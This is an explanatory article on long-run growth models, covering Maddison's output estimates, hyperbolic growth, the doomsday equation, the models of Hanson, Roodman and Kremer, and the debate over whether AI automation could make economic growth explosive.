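# Long-run economic growth models and whether automation could make growth accelerate

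## Growth rates, production functions and the meaning of explosive growth

Economic growth is an increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. The usual measure for the world is gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy adjusted for inflation. GWP barely changed from one generation to the next for most of recorded history, climbed noticeably in the nineteenth century, and has grown by several per cent a year since the Second World War. Economists disagree about whether automating human work in production and research will make growth accelerate again.

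### The record in numbers

Most long series of world output derive from the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison (2003) estimated world output at about $103 billion in the year 1, $695 billion in 1820 and $37 trillion in 2001, in dollars of 1990 purchasing power. Output therefore rose nearly sevenfold in the first eighteen centuries and more than fiftyfold in the next 181 years. The growth rates below are Maddison's, and the doubling times are calculated from the output levels.

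| Period | World output growth per year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | about 5,400 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | about 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | about 215 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 74 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90% | 14 years |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% | 23 years |

Growth did not rise in every period. It dipped in the period of the two world wars, and it has never regained its 1950–1973 pace.

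The top rows are less reliable than the bottom ones. Maddison warned that estimates before 1820 rely more on conjecture, and the economist Brad De Long explained how such conjecture works in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998, reprinted by Equitable Growth in 2014). A pre-industrial population with plenty of food roughly doubles every generation, growing about 2.5% a year, but the world's population grew at only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345. Food must therefore have been scarce and incomes close to subsistence, so output can be estimated by multiplying population by a subsistence income. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) starts a series this way, multiplying 4 million people in 10,000 BCE by $400 each to get $1.6 billion. By construction, then, ancient GWP grows at almost the same rate as ancient population. Newer series don't provide much of an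 independent check. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) runs to 2025, but still uses Maddison's growth rates before 1820.

Maddison's estimates may also understate modern growth, because they value past output at recent prices and make no allowance for goods that nobody could buy in the past. De Long reckoned that three quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and therefore multiplied the rise in output per person since then by four, a correction De Long called somewhat arbitrary. Spread over two centuries, it would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

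Total output can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more. From 1000 to 1820 it grew mostly because there were more people. Population quadrupled while income per person rose by about half, according to the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*, a summary of Maddison's findings. Since 1820 both have risen several times over.

Output per person in the United States has grown more steadily than GWP. The Stanford economist Charles Jones stresses in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that it has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. It rose almost twentyfold over that period, and electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer all arrived without any lasting change in the growth rate. Economists treat the United States as the frontier, meaning the place with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person.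 World output can speed up while growth at the frontier holds steady, because GWP also reflects population growth and poorer countries catching up.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, contrasts these two trends. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only about five hundred more to reach 3%, which Davidson dates to shortly after 1900. Maddison's period averages do not pass 3% until after 1950, so that date is uncertain. Extending the world trend gives a forecast of faster growth, while extending the American one gives another century at 2%.

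### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate grows exponentially, and its doubling time stays the same. For a growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or roughly 70 divided by the rate in per cent when the rate is low. Output doubles in 35 years at 2% a year, in a little over seven years at 10%, and in about two years and eight months at 30%. A decade at 2% makes an economy 22% larger, while a decade at 30% makes it almost fourteen times as large. The economist Matt Clancy, in a passage in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, points out that ten years at 20% would equal about 90 years of progress at the twentieth century's pace. Ten years at 30% would equal about 130 years.

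Exponential growth describes the very long run poorly. Human population grew at a roughly steady rate from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. If it had kept growing at that rate, there would be about 0.2 billion people today instead of 8 billion, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

In hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with the level of output. The usual equation is

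dY/dt = a Y^c

where Y is output, a is a constant, and c sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a Y^(c−1). If c equals 1, Y drops out and growth is exponential. If c is above 1, a bigger economy grows faster, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. With c = 2 it takes exactly half as long. The table starts both kinds of economy with a first doubling of 35 years.

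| Doubling | Exponential: years it takes | Exponential: years since start | Hyperbolic (c = 2): years it takes | Hyperbolic (c = 2): years since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 2nd | 35 | 70 | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| 3rd | 35 | 105 | 8.8 | 61.3 |
| 4th | 35 | 140 | 4.4 | 65.6 |
| 5th | 35 | 175 | 2.2 | 67.8 |
| 10th | 35 | 350 | 0.07 | 69.9 |

Under hyperbolic growth, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 years, so the equation reaches infinite output at a finite date. This happens for any c above 1, but with c = 1.1 and the same first doubling time, that date is about 520 years away. Roodman fitted a related curve with random variation to output since 10,000 BCE.

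In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2020) note that basic physics rules out both infinite output and exponential growth that continues forever. But they take seriously the possibility that output could resemble one of these paths for a while, until land or energy runs short.

In most of the debate, "explosive growth" refers only to how fast the economy grows. Davidson defines it as growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define it more precisely, requiring GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. They compare GWP with its earlier peak so that a recovery from a catastrophe doesn't count. They also require that the figures be ones a competent statistical agency would report, with new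 products included.

So an economy can be explosive without being hyperbolic, for instance by growing at a constant 35%. A hyperbolic economy may also spend centuries well below the threshold for explosive growth; the one in the table crosses it only about four years before the date when its output becomes infinite. Theorists sometimes use stricter definitions. Trammell and Korinek define a "Type I growth explosion" as one in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, and a "Type II" explosion as one in which output reaches infinity in finite time.

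### Production functions and ideas

To say why growth might speed up, one needs an account of where output comes from. Economists write it as a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The commonest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In competitive markets, α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about a third. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they take output growth, subtract the part that extra capital and labour account for, and call the remainder TFP growth. If output per person and capital per person both grow at 2% a year, capital accounts for a third of that growth, and the remaining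 1.3 percentage points or so are TFP growth.

If K and L both double while A stays fixed, output doubles. This property is called constant returns to scale, and it makes sense because a second factory identical to the first, with an identical workforce, should make as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26% when α is one third, because the same workers have to operate twice as many machines.

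That asymmetry matters because people can accumulate capital by investing output. Suppose a country invests a fixed share of its income in machines. Once it has 10% more machines, it has only about 3% more output, and so only about 3% more to invest. Investment is then a smaller percentage of the capital stock, so capital grows more slowly, and its growth rate falls again the next year. With A and L fixed, growth slows toward zero.

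The type of growth depends on the sum of the exponents on all the accumulable inputs, provided that each grows in proportion to the output invested in it. If the sum is below 1, growth from accumulation alone fades. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Labour was accumulable for most of history, since more food meant more surviving children. It no longer is in rich countries, and Davidson dates the break to around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. A machine that could do everything a worker does would be accumulable in the way workers once were, and much of the argument about automation depends on this.

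TFP differs from capital and labour because it reflects ideas, which are nonrival. One producer's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Any number of factories can use the same tractor design at once, whereas a tractor can plough only one field at a time. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on the nonrivalry of ideas. A second factory needs its own machines and workers but can use the existing design, so doubling capital and labour is enough to double output. Doubling TFP as well quadruples output, so production has increasing returns to scale when ideas are counted among the inputs.

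As a result, markets pay inventors poorly. With constant returns to capital and labour, paying each of them what its last unit adds uses up all output, leaving nothing to reward ideas in the same way. Trammell and Korinek cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating firms keep about 2% of the value they create.

### How easily one input replaces another

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes a particular degree to which machines can substitute for people, and relaxing that assumption can greatly change a model's results. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody would buy extra left shoes just because their price fell.

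For inputs or tasks X₁, X₂ and so on, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on that add up to 1, the general formula is

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Economists call it the constant-elasticity (CES) production function. As σ approaches 1 it turns into Cobb-Douglas.

Suppose two tasks have equal weights and each produces 1 unit, so that output is 1. Machines then raise the first task to 10 units, and later to 100, while the second stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, output rises to 1.8 and then to 1.98, but it can never reach 2 however much the first task produces. If σ is 2, output rises to 4.3 and then to about 30. Cobb-Douglas lies between, at 3.2 and 10, and in both of these cases output has no ceiling. When σ is below 1, each task is essential and the scarce one limits the total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links.

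The elasticity also determines each input's share of spending. When σ is below 1, an input's price falls so much as it becomes abundant that its share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which took a larger share of people's incomes when it was scarce. Factory goods, by contrast, substitute easily for handmade ones, and people spent a larger share of their incomes on them as they became plentiful.

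### Level effects and growth effects

Even a large benefit may not permanently change the growth rate. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's essay. Suppose that all software became free and that this raised output by 2%. An economy used to growing at 2% would grow at about 4% that year, then return to 2% the next. Output would stay 2% above its old path permanently, which puts it one year ahead. This is a level effect, whereas a growth effect changes the growth rate itself. If the rate rose from 2% to 2.5%, output would be 28% above the old path after fifty years and 63% above it after a hundred, and the gap would keep widening.

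The distinction is less clear when a level effect is large and fast. An innovation that doubled output once, over twenty years, would raise annual growth from 2% to about 5.6% for those years. If the same doubling took two years, growth would be 44% a year, which is explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition even if growth then fell back to 2%. For this reason, they count rapid automation over a short period as one route to explosive growth.

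*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes how widely views on AI and growth differ. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise the level of US output by less than 2% over ten years, which is less than it grows in an ordinary year, while others consider world growth above 30% a year plausible. They disagree about how much human work machines can take on, how soon, and how much the remaining human work would hold back the rest of the economy.

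## Fitting a single growth curve to thousands of years of output

One way to predict whether growth will speed up again is to fit a curve to the longest available record of population or output and extend it into the future. Such a model leaves out individual countries, industries and policies, and represents humanity as a single system whose growth depends almost entirely on its size.

### The doomsday equation

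The best-known curve of this kind came from the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so a bigger population grows more slowly. People can communicate and cooperate, so a bigger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. In its simplest form, the idea is

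g = s y^B

where y is the size of the population, g is its growth rate, and s and B are constants. When y rises by 1%, g rises by about B%. This is the hyperbolic equation from the previous section with B standing for c − 1, so growth is hyperbolic for any B above 0. The solution is

y = [s B (T − t)]^(−1/B)

where t is the date and T is the date at which y becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They found a B of about 1.01 and a T of 2026.87 (Friday, 13 November 2026), give or take five and a half years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. Because B is so close to 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until T, so it doubles whenever the time left halves. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict T to within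 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", von Foerster, Mora and Amiot used their population curve to argue for holding families to about two children. They didn't expect the population to become infinite, and they joked that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving.

That Friday has now passed, with about 8 billion people alive. The formula was surprisingly accurate for a few decades. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. But by then it had to grow by 3% a year to stay on the curve, and it was growing by about 1.5%. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for the start of 2000, when there were a little over 6 billion, and 27 billion for the start of 2020, when there were just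 under 8 billion. Population growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, as Roodman notes, and has since fallen by half.

The population curve failed because people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Output kept growing quickly after births slowed, which is one reason later authors preferred to fit curves to output.

### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can become much faster over time without accelerating smoothly. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) described history as a few long periods, each with its own constant growth rate. A new "mode" of growth starts as a tiny part of the old economy, grows faster than the rest, and eventually dominates. Farming populations, for example, seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before they outnumbered foragers.

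Hanson used De Long's estimates of world output but replaced the oldest ones, giving 54 observations reaching back to 2 million BC. The preferred fit uses the CES formula from the previous section to combine three exponential modes. The switch between modes is sudden when the formula's exponent is large and gradual when it is near zero.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
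| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. In this fit, the industrial transition is so gradual that it was only about half complete in 2000, when output was doubling roughly every 15 years. Hanson also tried a sum of exponentials, which required four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year mode has no obvious historical counterpart and seems only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

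Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. If the next growth mode brings a similar speedup, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between one and a little over two weeks. The date of the transition is much less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as the earlier modes, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently gave 2067 or 2075.

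In a later abstract, Hanson is more cautious and says the evidence only "weakly" suggests a growth mode in which the economy doubles within days. His later post *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that within a century or so the economy will start doubling every month or faster.

Two transitions are limited evidence for this. Hanson adds a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years, but brain size isn't output. The model also doesn't explain why a faster mode must exist. Hanson suggests that modes begin when they do because each needs an economy of some minimum size or density. If so, a new mode should be visible while it is still small. In 1750, world output took about a century to double, but the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. Hanson pointed to computer hardware as a possible present-day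 equivalent.

Hanson ran one out-of-sample test, fitting the models to data up to 1900 and projecting output over the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late.

After first predicting too little growth, the preferred version predicted too much for the years since then. When two modes contribute equally, the CES formula makes total growth the average of their growth rates. In 2020 that would have been about 5.5% a year, enough to double output in twelve or thirteen years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

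### Roodman's random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, went back to the smooth curve and added chance. A plague or a lost invention does more than lower output for a year. It leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly, so the delay carries forward. Earlier regressions had attached a separate error to each observation and ignored this. Roodman's equation for the change in output over a very short time dt is

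dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic feedback. The second is a steady gain or loss, such as the loss from forgetting old techniques. The third is the random part, where dW is a tiny step of a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks.

The square root is there for convenience. If one tracks X = Y^(−B) instead of Y, the equation becomes one that financial economists use for interest rates, and its probabilities have exact formulas. Output is infinite when X = 0, so the economy explodes if X, a drifting random walk, ever hits zero. This approach requires the same B to govern both the feedback and the shocks, and Roodman warns that this may distort the estimate of how random history has been.

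Roodman chose the constants that made each observation most probable given the one before it, a method called maximum likelihood. To check the method, he simulated histories with a known B and tried to recover it. The estimates scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the older kind of regression.

The preferred data consist of 36 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one per decade after 1950. Annual figures include recessions and recoveries, and Roodman suspected that these returns to trend would bias B downwards.

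| Output series | B (standard error) | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| Same, with ancient figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with ancient figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
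| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Every version gives a B well above zero, and in the annual series from 1 million BCE a formal test firmly rejected exponential growth. The 95% range around 2047 runs from 2031 to 2063. Under the fitted equation, starting from output in 2019, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That figure accounts only for randomness within the equation, not for the far larger chance that the equation is wrong.

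Chance matters much more when the simulations start from earlier dates. Roodman ran the fitted equation forward from 10,000 BCE many times. The median history exploded in 1527, one exploded before 3000 BCE, and some had not exploded by 5000 CE. When the data start a million years ago, about 98% of simulated histories never take off. Either humanity was lucky, or one equation with fixed constants can't describe both the time before language and the time since. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE partly for that reason.

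### What today's growth rate implies

The 2047 date conflicts with the growth that the world actually has. To see this, leave out the random shocks and the steady loss. Putting the solution for y back into g = s y^B gives a growth rate of 1/[B(T − t)], so

years left = 1 / (B × growth rate)

With B = 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, output would become infinite about 61 years after 2019, around 2080. For this to happen in 2047, only 28 years after 2019, growth in 2019 would have to have been about 6.5%, more than twice the actual rate. Even at the average rate from 2000 to 2019, about 3.7%, it would take 50 years.

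The shortcut doesn't cause the gap. For the series that starts in 1 million BCE with annual data, Roodman reports s as well as B. Putting those constants and 2019 output into the formulas gives growth of about 5% and an explosion in about 2058, close to the table's 2060.

The gap arises because the equation starts only from the level of output in 2019, $73.6 trillion, and assigns it the growth rate that the whole historical pattern implies. If the economy has been growing unusually slowly for its size, the projection assumes that growth returns to that rate at once.

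Roodman's tests show that the world economy has been growing slowly for its size. For each date, Roodman refitted the equation using only earlier data, simulated output at that date many times, and checked where the actual figure fell among the simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th, even though the earlier data by then included the early industrial revolution. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. When the equation is fitted to the whole series, actual output falls to a lower percentile at every step from 1960 onwards. If the equation were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, without long runs of either.

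The estimates in the table show the same pattern. The median date is 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. Adding nineteen years of data made the date sixteen years later, so it has been receding almost as fast as time passes.

Other fits show that the projected date of infinite output depends heavily on the period chosen. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a feedback strength similar to Roodman's, at which an economy growing at 1% would reach infinite output in about 200 years. Extrapolating from growth between 500 and 1000 CE put the date around 2100, while using growth from 1300 to 1950 put it in the later twentieth century.

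### Reading an impossible answer

Output can't be infinite, and Roodman doesn't think it will be. An infinity in a model usually means that the model is being applied where something it leaves out starts to matter. For example, the equation ignores delays by treating innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly, which may be close enough at 1% growth a year but not at 1% an hour. Adding delays would remove the infinity, but output could still become enormous, and Roodman names AI as the most plausible way for that to happen.

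The model also leaves out the natural world, so Roodman built a version without randomness in which technology, capital, population, education and natural resources jointly produce output. With resources fixed, output still explodes. Roodman then let resources regrow by 0.1% a year while production used them up. The regrowth at first brought the take-off forward by about a thousand years. But as output soared, it consumed resources faster until they ran out, and output fell to zero. This collapse is a poor forecast because the share of output going to each use never changes, so nobody conserves anything or switches to another source of energy. Still, this version is a counterexample to the claim that every accelerating model ends in infinity, which some people use to dismiss them all.

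Roodman concludes more broadly that the economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In the version with fixed resources, starting every input except population at 0.03117 leads to an explosion, while starting them at 0.03107 leads to permanent decline. Roodman also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. If output can expand every input, including technology, the exponents from the previous section normally add up to more than 1. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input, usually labour or technology, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output.

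The weak point of this argument is its treatment of population. Higher output no longer increases the number of workers in rich countries, but Roodman treats it as if it still does over the very long run.

The theory also allows a check on B. Let β stand for how fast ideas get harder to find, so that a higher β means research has to grow faster to keep technology improving at the same rate. Under simplifying assumptions, Roodman's B of 0.55 corresponds to a β of about 0.8. But when Roodman reworked US research data for 1930–2015, the result was a β of 4, which corresponds to a B of about 0.15. Growth would still be hyperbolic, but starting from 3% a year, output would become infinite in about 220 years instead of 61. So even someone who accepts the theory has to decide whether twelve thousand years of rough estimates or 85 years of better ones are more relevant.

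### Where the ancient figures come from

Most of the observations before 1500 are reconstructions. Roodman relies on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for population figures back to 10,000 BCE. They drew on evidence such as ancient Chinese and Roman censuses, and others have used estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could support. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones jokingly admit that they occasionally made up numbers without evidence.

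Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%. Roodman explains that authors have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement doesn't show that the figures are accurate.

Before 10,000 BCE the evidence is thinner still. The ecologist Edward Deevey estimated that there were 125,000 people a million years ago and 1 million people 300,000 years ago. Hanson considered these figures outdated speculation and used others, including half a million people around 750,000 BCE. Roodman traced the half-million estimate to its source and found an apparent arithmetic error. Multiplying the source's stated area by its stated population density gives nearly 10 million people.

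Incomes require a further step. De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, populations grew faster where people were richer, with each extra percentage point of population growth going with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long then used ancient population growth to infer ancient incomes. Roodman objects that this takes a relationship from a period when people were escaping subsistence and applies it to one when they were not. The results also disagree with Maddison's later figures:

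| Year | Maddison: income per person | De Long's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $467 | $404 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 |

Maddison estimates that income fell slightly in the first thousand years and then rose by a quarter. De Long's method implies that it rose by more than a fifth in the first thousand years and then almost levelled off.

Roodman's method has problems too. He uses Maddison's figures where they exist and fills the gaps by assuming that income rises and falls with population. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400.

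Because the data are poor, Roodman's fit gives the oldest observations only about a third of the weight of modern ones. Roodman also scaled the ancient figures up and down, by a factor of up to about 2.7 for the oldest, and the median date moved by only three or four years. This shows that the overall acceleration doesn't depend on the exact ancient totals. The scaling is a weaker test of the path in between, because it shifts all the old figures in the same direction. If the estimate for the year 1 were too low and the one for 1000 too high, growth between them would look much faster than it was.

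### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Such errors matter because smooth-curve models and models with a few jumps differ most in the period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If growth sped up throughout those millennia, the industrial revolution continued an old trend, but if the growth rate stayed flat and then jumped, there may be no trend to extrapolate.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for signs of acceleration before the industrial revolution and found very few. Garfinkel mainly challenged the economist Michael Kremer, whose theory that larger populations produce more ideas predicts such acceleration. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel still fitted the doomsday equation to the standard population estimates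 up to 1700, and got a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which means exponential growth, and ends just below Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the population figures are so unreliable.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years, far more than anyone believes. But Christiano agreed that this argument depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate would imply a hundredfold rise over those ten thousand years. The standard series already show output rising more than sixtyfold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, so a moderate error in one ancient estimate could remove most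 of the apparent acceleration.

They still disagreed about which story to believe when the data can't decide. Christiano favoured smooth but noisy acceleration, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers. Three separate exponentials can bend to fit almost any record, so a good fit is less impressive. Christiano added that growth clearly accelerated continuously after 1500, when the figures are better, and that three plain exponentials fit that period terribly. (Hanson's gradual transition is an attempt to fix exactly this, with an extra adjustable number for each transition.)

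Garfinkel answered that a messy transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave growth a one-off boost after 1500. Foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow for different reasons. Foragers who kept moving couldn't accumulate much capital, and farming societies had to get nearly all their energy from plants and animals.

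Christiano objected that a long list of differences makes a jump harder to explain, because the changes would all have to happen at about the same time. Garfinkel cited the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example of how one change might set off others. In Allen's account, trade raised wages in England, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

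Archaeology could in principle settle some of this. Researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. In several regions these counts show bursts of growth that researchers link to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel took this as weak evidence for jumps, but allowed a one-in-three chance that the counts are almost useless for this purpose. Christiano pointed out that the bursts come at different times in different places, which smooth growth with a lot of noise would also produce. Researchers may also be using the burst itself to date the start of "intensive" farming.

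Roodman replied that Garfinkel's essay mostly tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as growth in proportion to size, which means B = 1. Roodman argued that evidence against B = 1 isn't evidence against B = 0.55, and that any B above zero eventually leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also asked for a precise account of the errors each model allows, since without one nobody can say that a curve fits badly. On the main point, Roodman conceded that the high figures for the nineteenth century suggest growth may indeed accelerate in episodes, and thought it quite possible that all the episodes are in the past.

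Steady growth isn't a safe forecast even if past growth came in jumps. Garfinkel reasoned that if growth has jumped twice, a simple prior would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though this doesn't indicate when it would happen. Two jumps in roughly twelve thousand years suggest a chance of less than 2% per century. But Christiano thought it more natural to count in doublings of output, because a faster-growing economy changes more each year. Output has doubled between fifteen and sixteen times since 10,000 BCE. Two jumps in that many doublings, with about four doublings per century at recent rates, suggest a chance of around 40% per century. Both figures are crude, but the choice between counting years and counting doublings clearly matters more than the difference between smooth growth and jumps.

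### The slowdown since the 1960s

Counting in doublings also makes the recent slowdown harder to dismiss, because the period since 1973 is a tiny fraction of the record in years but about a seventh of it in doublings. It is the part with the best data. With B = 0.55, each doubling should take about 68% as long as the one before. Output was doubling about every 14 years between 1950 and 1973, so the next doubling should have taken less than ten years. At the average rate from 1973 to 2001, it took 23 years, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19.

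Roodman replied that growth has slowed before, and that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. The current slowdown could be permanent or a pause lasting a century. Christiano agreed that decades of slow growth should raise the odds of stagnation, but still thought growth would more likely than not accelerate again eventually. Neither of them explained why growth slowed, and a defender of the smooth curve could give the same replies after almost any run of disappointing decades.

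Alexander (2019), in *1960*, offers an explanation. For most of history, more output led to more people, and more people led to more inventions. That loop weakened when births stopped keeping pace with output. If Alexander is right, a curve fitted to the whole record mostly describes a mechanism that no longer works, and extending it to 2047 makes little sense. Growth could accelerate again if more output again led to more inventors, and Alexander suggests that AI might make this possible because money could be spent on AI systems that do research.

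## Models in which people produce ideas

Alexander's explanation of the slowdown draws on a theory that economists had worked out in detail decades earlier. The theory has to explain how growth could speed up for thousands of years and then hold steady in the most advanced economies. In these models, whether growth speeds up or holds steady depends on whether extra output still leads to extra people and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

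### Why population growth might rise with population

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the doomsday equation without an economic theory. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived it from the assumptions that technology limits the size of the population and that people invent technology.

Suppose that a society farms a fixed amount of land. Its output is

Y = A P^(1−θ)

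where A is the level of technology, P is population, and θ is land's share of income, a number between 0 and 1. Output per person is then A P^(−θ), which falls as more people crowd onto the same land.

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income per person is above a certain level, population grows, and when income is below it, population shrinks. Population therefore settles wherever income equals that level, which we can call m. Setting A P^(−θ) equal to m gives P = (A/m)^(1/θ), so

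growth of P = (growth of A) / θ

If θ is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, who end up no richer than before.

The second assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because ideas are nonrival, each invention helps the whole society, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology twice as fast:

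growth of A = h P

where h is the average person's contribution. Putting the two results together gives

growth of P = (h/θ) P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. A population ten times as large produces ten times as many ideas, and its growth rate is ten times as high.

One objection is that crowded countries have often been poor and produced few inventions. Kremer replied that crowding reduces invention only if it makes people poorer. In his model, long-run population growth results from better technology, so income per person stays the same. Even a sudden rise in population would slow invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. The theory also doesn't imply that big countries grow faster than small ones, because a small country such as Belgium can use ideas from anywhere.

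### The test on a million years of population

Kremer divided the time from 1 million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each period with its average growth rate during that period. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82.

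Most of that 92% comes from the last two centuries, when population and its growth rate both rose enormously. Giving longer periods more weight reduces it to 62%. In the older data, population growth is far from proportional to population. In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.069% a year in the fourth millennium BC, when there were between 7 and 14 million people, and by 0.073% a year between the year 1 and 1600, when there were between 170 and 545 million. Under the theory, growth should have been more than ten times as fast in the later period.

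Kremer suggested that people moving into empty land might have boosted early population growth. Averages over longer periods do show growth accelerating, from less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% a year over the next ten thousand years. This acceleration supports some feedback from population to growth, though probably weaker than B = 1.

Kremer also considered errors in the ancient figures. Random errors would tend to hide the relationship between population size and growth. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth from then until the next date looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. This doesn't address Garfinkel's complaint that some of the oldest figures are close to guesswork, because errors in guesses aren't necessarily random.

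Technology might instead have accelerated by itself, with each invention making the next one easier regardless of how many people there were. Kremer calculated that, to reproduce the population record, this effect would have to be so strong that doubling the level of technology made technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but growth did not rise eightfold.

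### Regions cut off by the sea

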